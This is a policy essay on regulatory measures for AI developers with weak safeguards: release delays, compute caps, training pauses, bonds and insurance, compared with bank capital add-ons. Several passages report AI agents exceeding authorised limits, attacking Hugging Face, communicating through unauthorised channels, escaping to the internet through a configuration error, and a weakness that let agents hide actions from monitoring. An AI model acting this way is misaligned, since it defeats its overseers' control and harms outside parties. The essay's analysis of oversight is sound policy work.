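OpenAI also held back models in 2026, but without an order.

| Model | Who decided | What users had to do without |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | The Commerce Department, by order | The whole model, for 18 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department, by order | The whole model, for two weeks or more |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Early access, except for a small group |
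| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Advanced cyber functions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | The release planned for October |

GPT-5.6 is the hardest to classify. On 26 June OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI called this a short-term step and said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default" (NDTV Profit, 2026). OpenAI could legally have refused, but a refusal would have looked risky because the Commerce Department had shut off its main rival's best models two weeks earlier.

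OpenAI restricted what GPT-6 Astra would do more than who could use it. OpenAI said in its September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. Most customers could therefore still use the model for everything else, and OpenAI kept most of the revenue.

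OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra and shelved the public release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A filter on customers' requests would not have solved this, because the model could overstep its limits while carrying out a legitimate request. Zvi was already looking ahead to version 6.2 when he reviewed Anthropic's prospectus, so OpenAI may lose only the time between the two versions.

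Company and government decisions can also overlap. After Lutnick lifted the controls, Anthropic still coordinated with the government on which other partners would get Mythos 5. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, Anthropic again limited it to vetted partners.

The voluntary cases show that a developer can survive a delay and can switch off individual functions. They don't help much in deciding how long a regulator's delay should be. A company that holds back its own model already accepts that there is a problem, but a regulator needs an add-on for companies that don't.

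### What a month costs Developer D

D expects $10 billion a year from its new model, or $27.4 million a day, so a 30-day delay defers about $822 million. D eventually earns most of this money if its next model also comes out a month later, but loses it if the next model arrives on its original date. Fable 5 was the newest version for 84 days, and a 30-day delay would have taken up more than a third of that time.

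The same 30 days can cost other developers much more or much less.

| Situation | Cost of a 30-day delay |
|---|---|
| D, if customers buy nothing in the meantime | $822 million |
| D, if they spend money on its older models at a rate of $6 billion a year | $329 million |
| A smaller rival that expects $1 billion a year from its model | $82 million |
| A developer that gives its model away | Close to nothing |

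A delay also costs the developer more if a competitor releases a similar model in the meantime, because some customers will leave and never come back. A delay just before a share sale costs more too, as Anthropic found.

The cost of a delay to the developer doesn't depend on how dangerous its model is. Suppose D's weak filters would lead to $120 million of damage a year. A 30-day delay in which D didn't fix the filters would prevent about $10 million of damage and cost D up to $822 million. If the damage would be $120 billion a year, the same delay would prevent about $10 billion at the same cost to D. The smaller rival's model might be just as dangerous as D's, but the delay would cost the rival a tenth as much.

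A regulator could try to even this out by setting longer delays for smaller developers. The rival would then have to wait 300 days to lose as much as D loses in 30. That might put equal pressure on both companies, but there is no reason to think the rival needs ten times as long to fix a filter.

Delays are also harder than capital add-ons to match to small shortfalls. The ECB's smallest add-on for bad loans in 2025 was three basis points, which would cost a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets about €1.8 million a year on the earlier assumptions. One day's delay costs D $27.4 million. For D's minor shortfall, which takes only modest work to repair, even a single day would probably be excessive.

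### Using the time

The regulator should base the length of a delay on how long the required work will take. In D's material case, the previous section's test required about 370 independent attempts to get past the filters, all of them unsuccessful. If D needs ten days to strengthen the filters and the testers can then make 20 attempts a day, the repair and the test take about 29 days. D could dispute the ten days or the 20 attempts a day, which it couldn't do if the regulator simply announced a one-month delay.

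Even then, the regulator should make release conditional on the test and treat the 29 days as a forecast. If the release date were fixed, D would gain nothing by finishing early and could release the model unrepaired the day after the deadline. A condition would save D $27.4 million for every day it finished sooner. The regulator should have to review the delay every 30 days and give reasons for extending it, because otherwise a slow tester could keep D off the market indefinitely.

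If defenders outside the company get a model before the public does, they can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers can look for them. InfoQ reports that Mythos had found 23,019 issues, including 6,202 of high or critical severity. If software makers could fix 100 of these serious issues a day, they would need about two months to fix them all. Giving them that time could justify a period of restricted access even for a developer with excellent filters, so a restriction imposed for this reason is not really a response to a poor self-assessment.

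In the material case, the regulator would have to choose between restricting customers and restricting functions. Suppose vetted organisations would provide $2 billion of the $10 billion. Admitting only them would cost D about $22 million a day, while refusing everyone's security requests would cost $2.7 million. Refusing those requests is the better choice if testers can't get past the refusals. Restricting customers makes more sense if they can, or if the danger isn't confined to one kind of request.

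In the serious case, D has no repair to finish, so the regulator couldn't forecast when the delay would end. The delay would protect people from misuse by customers better than any other measure considered so far, but it would be a ban with regular reviews.

### The model inside the company

A delayed release doesn't stop D from using the model internally. D's staff could still give the model access to the company's code and computers, and D might use it more than it otherwise would, since the computing power reserved for customers would be idle. Thieves could still steal the weights.

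OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July, described in the senators' letter, began in an internal evaluation, so delaying a public release would not have prevented it.

The June order did restrict use inside Anthropic, but only by foreign employees. It barred them from Mythos 5 until 26 June and from Fable 5 until 30 June. Rozenshtein warned that such controls might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A regulator worried about internal use would do better to require monitoring and containment for everyone or, in a serious case, a pause in training.

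### Who picks the customers?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said of the GPT-5.6 release that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (CNA). Being picked can be very valuable. If 100 companies can use the best model to find flaws in their software and their competitors can't, the competitors will lobby for access, and officials can reward their friends by granting it.

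They can also punish their enemies. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military contracts, and the Secretary of Defense publicly celebrated the June order. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the same administration, couldn't tell whether the order targeted Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. Because Lutnick gave no reasons, outsiders had no good way to find out which.

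Supporters of restricted access can reply that someone has to choose who gets access. When Anthropic limits Mythos to vetted partners, it makes that choice, and it may prefer the customers who pay most. Officials may also know things about a customer that the developer doesn't, such as links to a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it follows a fair and transparent process set out in law.

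This reply justifies some government involvement but doesn't require officials to write a list of names. The regulator could instead publish the conditions a customer has to meet, such as a verified identity, secure systems and records of how its staff use the model. D would have to admit any customer that met them, and a customer that D turned away could appeal. The government could object to a particular customer on intelligence grounds but would have to show its evidence to a judge, in private if necessary.

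Published conditions would still favour large companies, which can more easily afford secure systems and the staff to document them. A small security firm might need months to qualify. The regulator should therefore prefer a restriction on functions where it would protect the public equally well, because it applies to every customer and officials do not have to choose who gets access.

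## Could a limit on computing power or growth be the add-on?

A regulator could cap a developer's computing power and adjust the cap in steps as small as those of a capital add-on. It could also measure computing power more precisely than it can measure a model's safety. But a cap on training mainly affects the developer's next model and does little about weak safeguards on existing models. A fixed cap also allows more capable models every year, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power.

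Banking has a precedent for limiting growth. In 2018 the US Federal Reserve stopped Wells Fargo from growing because the bank's controls were weak, and kept the limit in place for more than seven years.

### The cap on Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts and credit cards in customers' names without their knowledge. On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve (2018) ordered the bank not to grow beyond its total assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion, until it had sufficiently improved its governance and controls. American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* calls the order unprecedented.

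Wells Fargo could still take deposits and make loans under the cap, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Fed bans Wells Fargo from growing after repeat scandals* (2018). The Fed measured compliance by average assets over two quarters, so briefly exceeding the cap was not a breach. For the cap to be lifted, the bank had to carry out plans for stronger board oversight and risk management, then have outside experts review the improvements. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after finding that the bank had met these conditions. The Fed ended the rest of the order in March 2026, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*.

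The cap probably cost the bank little at first. *Fed shackles weigh on Wells Fargo* reports that the bank's assets fell to $1.895 trillion by the end of 2018, 3% below the cap. The cost would have risen later, but any estimate depends on how fast the bank would otherwise have grown. At 3% a year, it would have had about $450 billion more in assets after seven years. If each extra dollar of assets earned 1% a year, the bank lost about $17 billion of profit over those years, or about $30 billion at 5% growth. Even the lower figure is far more than ANZ's add-on has cost its shareholders.

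Evidence that this pressure sped up the repairs is hard to find. Under the Fed's original timetable, the first outside review was due by the end of September 2018, and the bank later expected the cap to last through 2019. The cap lasted until 2025, longer than the add-ons at the three Australian banks that eventually satisfied APRA. Wells Fargo may have had more to fix, since it once faced more than a dozen regulatory orders. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, credited the repair to the bank's managers, its board and strict supervision, according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). The cap was part of that supervision, but there is no similar bank without a cap to compare Wells Fargo with.

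The Fed set the cap at the bank's existing size, which was easy to measure and explain, rather than calculating it from the harm that weak controls might cause. An AI regulator could likewise cap a developer's computing power at its current level, but it would first have to decide which computing power to count.

### Four things to cap

AI developers use computing power to train models, run experiments, answer customers' requests and operate AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) inside the company. A regulator could cap the computing power used for any of these.

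| What the regulator caps | What the cap restrains | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for one training run | The size of the next model | A cloud provider, or inspectors at the developer's own data centres |
| All training compute in a year | Experiments and further training as well | The same, with access to records that separate training from other uses |
| Compute for serving users | The amount of customer use | A cloud provider, or auditors of the developer's bills and traffic |
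| Agents inside the company | The amount of work that AI does there | Evaluators with access to internal logs |

Most proposals that give numbers apply them to single training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them set compute thresholds, and their outright bans begin at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also limits further training of existing models. Otherwise, a developer could improve an old model in several stages while keeping each run under the cap.

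A yearly cap on all training compute would close that gap and let the developer choose which runs to give up. But it would also cover safety experiments unless the regulator exempted them.

Capping the computing power a developer can use to serve users would cut its revenue immediately, but the developer would probably drop its least profitable customers, who may not be the most dangerous. The previous section showed that admitting fewer users at random reduces the danger much less than screening them does.

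A limit on the number of internal agents would address a different danger, that of agents acting together. About 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated through an unauthorised channel in July 2026, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to the METR investigation cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). A limit of 100 agents would have prevented a group that size, though nobody knows how many the attack needed. A developer could also easily get around the limit by running fewer agents for longer or giving each one more to do. A cap on the compute the agents use would be harder to evade.

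### Who can count compute?

To calculate the compute for a training run, an inspector multiplies the number of chips by their full speed, the running time and the share of full speed that the run achieves. Suppose Developer D rents 100,000 chips for 100 days, and each can perform 10^15 operations per second. At full speed they would perform about 8.6×10^26 operations. If D achieves 40% of full speed, the run uses about 3.5×10^26 operations, and at 50% it uses 4.3×10^26. The inspector can get the number of chips and days from the rental bill, but needs technical records to learn the share of full speed.

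Cloud providers could supply much of this information. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) explains how auditors could work out each customer's total compute from records of allocated machines, bills and usage. A customer could spread its work over several providers to hide the total, so the providers would have to share information.

Chip makers know how many chips they have sold and to whom, but not what the buyers do with them. Their sales records could still provide an upper limit on a buyer's computing. With 100,000 of these chips, D could perform at most about 3.2×10^27 operations in a year, however it used them.

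If D owns its data centres, an inspector has no cloud provider to ask. The inspector would also have to tell training apart from ordinary use of a finished model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses methods for this, but they depend on the chip owner's cooperation. The paper warns that a violator could do forbidden research on secret computers and use monitored ones only for the large training runs that follow.

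A 2023 US executive order required reports from developers above a compute threshold and from providers hosting very large clusters of chips. A new president revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that such reporting is workable but that nobody has tested its accuracy against companies trying to evade it. Its review of existing rules found no independent technical way to confirm the training compute that developers report.

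This is a serious weakness in a treaty between countries that distrust each other. It matters less for an add-on, because the regulator would be checking one company it already supervises. It could send inspectors and demand logs, which would be less reliable than a bank's audited accounts but probably good enough to enforce a cap.

### A cap that loosens over time

The regulator may count compute correctly and still misjudge how capable a model that compute can produce. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, a developer limited to 10^26 FLOP can then train a model that would have needed 3×10^26 FLOP a year earlier. After two years at that rate, the same cap allows a model that would have needed 9×10^26 FLOP at the start.

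Nobody knows exactly how fast algorithms are improving. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of roughly five to 14 months.

| Time for the required compute to halve | Gain in efficiency per year | What a cap of 10^26 FLOP permits after two years |
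|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | The equivalent of 3.3×10^26 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | The equivalent of 8×10^26 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | The equivalent of 2.8×10^27 |

The rate may have risen since 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. As head of Anthropic, he sees more of this than outsiders do. But Exame reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes most of OpenAI's faster progress in 2026 to long-term investment in research and computing power, though he thinks AI may help discover better methods for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, as early as 2027.

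A regulator could lower the cap every year to compensate, but it would have to guess the rate. If it assumed a yearly gain of 2.8 times and the true figure was 5.3, the permitted model would still grow by the equivalent of nearly 90% a year. If the true figure was 1.8, the permitted model would shrink by more than a third. Inflation had the opposite effect on Wells Fargo's cap, tightening it in real terms each year without any decision by the Fed.

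These errors matter less for a short add-on. A cap that lasts three months would loosen by about 30% at the central estimate. Compute is also only loosely tied to risk, which is a more basic problem. A developer can make a model more capable after pretraining, or give it better tools, with relatively little extra compute. The amount of compute, like Mehta's compute-at-risk score, is also the same whether or not the model's safeguards work.

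### Limits on capability and speed

Amodei therefore prefers to limit capability directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlines five principles for a federal law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would let an agency block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He doesn't propose specific thresholds.

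In November, Pachocki suggested a common capability ceiling until developers can monitor their models better. One measure he mentions is a model's error in predicting the next piece of text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, this error fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. He expects new capabilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they would be, and he isn't proposing that range as the ceiling. Exame points out that developers use different data, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing its error. For this reason, Pachocki wants to combine several measures.

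Amodei also proposes a waiting period, which comes closer to a capital add-on. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future models, except perhaps for safety work. An agency could extend the period. A regulator could set 60 days for everyone and add 30 for a developer whose risk report was too optimistic.

The more the new model would have sped up D's research, the more a wait sets D back. If the model would make the research 20% faster, a 60-day wait sets D back by about ten days. If it would double the speed, the same wait sets D back by 30 days. The measure therefore delays D most when AI does a large part of the research, which is also when a regulator would most want people to have time to check it.

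Anthropic is trying a much shorter wait of 14 days. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that AI might need only six more generations once it begins to improve itself. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, while six 90-day waits add up to almost a year and a half. Somebody would also have to check that staff kept to the wait. An engineer would break the rule by asking the new model to repair even one line of training code, and probably only an evaluator inside the company would notice.

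### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried stricter limits than these on themselves.

| Developer and time | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use with tools of its most capable models | 11 days | Work on less capable models |
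| Anthropic, summer | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks | Other training |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Smaller internal research |

The August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, OpenAI said it wanted to strengthen its research environments, have people attack them, and extend its monitoring before it continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that its largest planned reinforcement-learning runs stayed on hold after the two weeks. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the largest on 28 August. It says meeting the new standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no amount.

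On 20 September, just over three weeks after that restart, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused again, more broadly than before. It had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found routes to the live internet and ways to communicate between systems that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, barred internet access and ended the pause on 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

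The second incident suggests that the August work had missed something important. Both times, OpenAI chose the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A regulator that imposed a pause would need to have outsiders carry out the final test, as the Fed did at Wells Fargo.

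*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's summer pause. The pause affected environments in which models practise tasks by trial and error, so Anthropic could stop the riskier ones without stopping all training. No incident prompted the second pause, according to Amodei. Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining from November to January to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows its developers' intentions. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with progress on security by January.

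One critic quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, suspects that Anthropic missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. Outsiders can't easily rule that out, because Anthropic set the original date itself. The pauses show that developers can stop only part of their training for weeks and then restart it. They are much weaker evidence that a company that disagreed with the regulator would use the time well.

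### Limits for Developer D

D's new model took 3×10^26 FLOP to train, and D is planning a larger one. In the minor case, the regulator could forbid D to start any training run above 3×10^26 FLOP until D has tested its filters against the newer tricks. If the next large run is three months away and the tests take 30 days, the limit costs D nothing. It costs D money only if late tests delay the run, which makes it a good response to a small weakness.

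In the material case, the regulator could hold back the large training run until the filters pass the outside test. The earlier estimate for the repair and test was 29 days. If D was about to start training a model that would add $5 billion a year to its revenue, a 29-day delay could cost it about $400 million. Refusing all security work for the same period would cost about $80 million and, unlike the cap, would reduce misuse of the current model. The regulator should therefore order the refusal first and use the cap only if D misses its deadline.

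In the serious case, the regulator could stop all training of more capable models and most internal use of agents with tools, much as OpenAI did in September. The regulator would still have to keep the existing model off the market. The training limit would prevent D from building a more dangerous model before anyone has found a safeguard for its existing one.

All three steps are easy to define and to lift, but D's shortfall concerns customers who misuse a finished model, so a limit on training would mainly put pressure on D. Such a limit would suit a different failing much better. If D's risk report claimed that models couldn't escape during training, and outside testers showed that they could, stopping the training would immediately remove most of the danger.

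### Safety work and rivals

Opponents argue that a cap would also slow safety research, because researchers need computing power to test safeguards and learn most about dangerous behaviour from the most capable models. Amodei replies that today's models offer "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, researchers can do a great deal without training a larger model. Anthropic says it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security during its delay and will move more than 100 others, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

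A developer under a compulsory cap might move those people to sales instead. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests setting thresholds for dangerous automated research and giving a developer that exceeds one an incentive to shift its resources. A cap could do this by exempting safety work, but the boundary is hard to draw. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, may make it both safer and more useful for building its successor. The regulator could limit the exemption to running existing models and let an outside evaluator approve any new training.

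The objection about rivals is stronger. Frontier training compute has doubled roughly every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. If D's compute stayed fixed for six months while its rivals continued at that pace, they would have twice as much as D. If a common limit allowed every developer only one doubling a year, rivals would have about 1.4 times as much as D after the same six months. An individual cap therefore does less damage to D, and gives less careful rivals less of an advantage, when everyone else has a limit too.

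This is part of the case for a common pace. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked growth. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* notes the companies might need a limited exemption from competition law to do so. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests the United States might start with domestic rules before seeking an international agreement.

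But a common limit can protect whoever is ahead. If every developer has to stay near its present size, as Wells Fargo did, the largest keeps its lead. A fixed ceiling would instead let smaller developers catch up, because they could grow until they reached it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting Amodei's company decide such questions while it is winning the race. He is right that a company with so much at stake shouldn't choose the limit, even if its concern is sincere, but that is a reason to let a regulator choose it, not to have no limit.

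Chinese developers could ignore an American limit. InfoCom reports that President Trump has used the risk that China will catch up to argue for milder rules. Amodei would tighten export controls on chips and chip-making equipment and cut off China's remote access to data centres. He thinks this would preserve enough of a lead for American companies to develop their models more carefully. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. Hot Air disagrees, and points to a Chinese model that scored only 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index. One index is weak evidence about the whole gap, but export controls could still fail. The objection is much stronger against a years-long slowdown of all American developers than against a month-long cap on one of them.

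## Could a bond or compulsory insurance be the add-on?

Bonds and insurance resemble a capital add-on in form more closely than any other candidate because they are amounts of money. A regulator could make Developer D put up another $50 million or $500 million, and release it once D had repaired its safeguards. These measures suit harms that are expensive but repairable. In a catastrophe, a sum that D could afford would pay for only a small part of the damage, insurers don't currently sell enough cover, and the money wouldn't stop an attack.

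### How an assurance bond works

An assurance bond is a sum that a firm puts at risk before it starts a dangerous activity. The firm either deposits the money or pays a surety, usually an insurer, to guarantee it. If the firm causes the harm the bond covers, the money goes towards repairing the damage. Otherwise the firm gets its deposit back, or the guarantee ends.

Costanza and Perrings (1990), in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, proposed assurance bonds for activities that might damage the environment in ways nobody could predict. A firm would deposit into an interest-bearing escrow account an amount equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it might cause. It would recover the deposit and part of the interest only if it proved that the damage had not happened or would not happen.

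This shifts the burden of proof to D. Normally a regulator has to show that D's filters are weak, and D benefits from any doubt. Under a bond, doubt costs D money until D resolves it. Perrings (1989), in *Environmental bonds and environmental research in innovative activities*, argued that firms otherwise have little reason to look for the future harms of an unprecedented activity. If tying up money costs D 6% a year, as in the earlier bank example, a $500 million deposit costs it $30 million a year. A $10 million test programme would then pay for itself if it released the deposit a year sooner.

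Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991), in *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, looked for the weaknesses of this idea in research on workers who post bonds as a guarantee against shirking. They focus on moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions. All three could arise with D:

- Whoever decides that D has forfeited its bond may gain from the decision. An employer can similarly keep a worker's bond by falsely accusing the worker of shirking. A court or another neutral body should therefore decide.
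- A developer may be unable to raise the deposit, even if its model would be safe and profitable.
- The law may limit what a regulator can demand in advance or confiscate afterwards.

An AI developer also has difficulty proving that harm won't happen. A mining company can show an inspector the restored land. D can show that its filters passed a test, but it can't show that nobody will ever get past them or that nobody has secretly copied the model's weights.

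### How large a bond?

Suppose D estimates that its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected cost is 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million a year. If the regulator thinks the chance is one in a hundred, the expected cost is $1 billion a year. The $900 million difference is a shortfall in money, like the €500 million gap between a bank's estimate of its capital needs and its supervisor's.

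| How the regulator sets the bond | Size | Yearly cost to D at 6% | Share of a $100 billion loss it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $6 million | 0.1% |
| Expected cost at 1 in 100 | $1 billion | $60 million | 1% |
| Expected cost at 1 in 50 | $2 billion | $120 million | 2% |
| Largest harm, as Costanza and Perrings propose | $100 billion | $6 billion | 100% |

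A bond equal to the expected cost of the attack would pay victims almost nothing if the attack happened. Such a bond is closer to a provision than to capital, because banks cover expected losses with provisions and hold capital for losses beyond those.

The size of the bond also depends on the estimated probability of an attack. The bond would be 20 times as large at a yearly chance of 1 in 50 as at 1 in 1,000. As explained earlier, a year without an attack hardly helps to tell which estimate is right, so D and the regulator could argue about the probability indefinitely.

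Costanza and Perrings avoid the argument by ignoring the probability and basing the bond on the largest harm. But a $100 billion bond would equal five years of D's revenue, and its $6 billion yearly cost would take more than half of what D expects from the new model. D would probably not release the model, so the bond would effectively ban it. Someone would also have to decide what the largest harm was, and people can always imagine a worse attack.

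### Coal companies that could not pay

American coal companies have posted bonds for decades. Before mining, a company must show that it can pay to restore the land afterwards. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Overview of Federal Coal Program* (2025) explains that the company gets its bond back when it finishes the restoration. If it forfeits the bond, the money pays for some or all of the work. Regulators reported holding about $10.2 billion in these bonds in 2017, according to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) by GAO, Congress's audit office.

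Some of the guarantees were "self-bonds", which federal law lets states accept. In a self-bond, a financially healthy company promises to pay without setting money aside. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Regulator Vows Changes to Mine Cleanup Program* (2016) reports that three of the four largest American coal companies filed for bankruptcy within a year, with more than $2 billion of self-bonds between them.

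Public News Service (2016) reports that regulators agreed to cut Arch Coal's obligation from almost $500 million to $75 million during its bankruptcy, and that Wyoming cut Alpha Natural Resources' from more than $400 million to $61 million. If the regulators had insisted on full bonds then, the companies might have gone out of business, leaving nobody to restore the land. GAO recommended that Congress consider abolishing self-bonds, but Congress had not done so by February 2026. A promise from D to pay for any harm would also be a self-bond, and D would be least able to keep it after a disaster.

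In West Virginia, sureties or collateral backed the bonds, but the sums were far too small. Restoring forfeited sites had cost $358.7 million, according to the West Virginia Legislative Auditor's *Special Reclamation Funds Report* (2021). The bonds at those sites totaled $35.9 million, or 10% of the cost, and the state collected $27.2 million of the bond money. The state had capped bonds at $5,000 an acre in 2001, but by 2019 an actuary estimated that future costs at an underground mine would be $16,715 an acre.

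This was partly a choice, because Congress let companies post smaller bonds if they also paid a production tax into a state fund, as ProPublica's *West Virginians Could Get Stuck Cleaning Up Coal Industry Messes* explains. So the West Virginia figures don't show that bonds must fall short, but they do show that a legislature can leave an amount unchanged for 20 years while costs rise.

West Virginia also gave discounts to companies that had won awards for restoring land. The auditor examined nine forfeited sites belonging to two of these companies. The state had collected less than $1 million in bonds for the sites and had already spent $4.5 million on them. An AI regulator might likewise be tempted to ask less of a developer with a good reputation.

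A surety can fail as well. When the mining company ERP laid off its entire staff in March 2020, the insurer Indemnity National had guaranteed about $125 million of ERP's bonds. State officials feared that collecting the money would bankrupt the insurer, which had guaranteed two-thirds of the state's mining bonds, so they asked a court to put ERP under a special receiver instead.

Officials estimated that cleaning up ERP's sites would cost more than $230 million, according to Mining Connection. The auditor thought the cost could reach $830 million for the permits that ERP still held a year later, assuming that bonds covered a tenth of it, as they had in the past. If cleanup estimates for land that anyone can inspect differ more than threefold, estimates of the damage from a cyberattack that hasn't happened will be much less certain.

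Bonds still seem better than nothing. James Boyd reviewed American rules of this kind and concluded that, despite their faults, they significantly improve deterrence, enforcement and cost recovery.

### How nuclear plants share the cost

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes every reactor owner contribute toward harm that no single firm could pay for. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the layers of money available after an accident.

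| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | A pool of private insurers | Up to $500 million |
| Contributions after the accident | All 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million each | Up to $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% | The same reactors | Up to $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The insurance is cheap. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025 for a single-reactor site, or 0.22% of the $500 million of cover. Insurers have decades of experience with reactors, and no accident has yet exceeded the first layer. The costliest, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Insurance adjusters paid evacuated families' living expenses during the emergency, much sooner than a lawsuit would have.

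In the second layer, owners promise to pay only after an accident, and then at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so paying the full contribution would take nearly seven years. This layer gives owners a reason to worry about one another's safety, but a regulator can't use it to put more pressure on one plant, because the maximum contribution is the same however well a reactor is run.

Critics see the overall cap as a subsidy, because owners don't pay for damage above it. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that victims get a dependable source of money that ordinary lawsuits might not provide.

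Sharing would raise much less money in AI because there are few frontier developers. If five of them promised $158 million each, the total would be $790 million. To reach $15 billion, each would have to promise $3 billion. A disaster that frightened investors away from AI could also weaken all five just when they had to pay.

### What insurers will cover

Most existing business policies don't mention generative AI, and insurers generally accept that these policies cover it, but that may soon change. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators have approved over 80% of such requests.

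Some insurers do offer cover. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. These products cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total, which would pay for 0.3% of a $100 billion loss. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds.

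According to CSIS, generative AI fails three of the nine conditions insurers use to judge whether a risk is insurable. The largest possible loss is too big, nobody knows how often losses will occur, and the customer knows far more about the risk than the insurer. Many customers also depend on the same few models, so one failure could lead to thousands of claims at once, and an insurer can't spread that risk as it spreads the risk of house fires.

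If a regulator required D to carry $1 billion of cover today, D might not find an insurer willing to sell it. The requirement would then keep D's model off the market, however good its filters were. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls halting AI development for lack of insurance "a pyrrhic victory". It prefers to require only the most advanced developers to insure themselves, and only against a few specific catastrophes. It also suggests that policymakers encourage these developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop on the Price-Anderson model for losses that private insurers can't absorb.

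A mutual would have to share losses among rival developers. Many large companies own a "captive", an insurer that covers only its owner. If the law accepted captives, the largest developers would in effect insure themselves, and no outsider would have a reason to question D's risk report. In a mutual, D's rivals would have that reason, because they would lose money if D caused a disaster. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes giving AI firms a similar reason to monitor one another, without an insurer, by making them collectively liable for catastrophic damage.

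### Liability for a disaster that didn't happen

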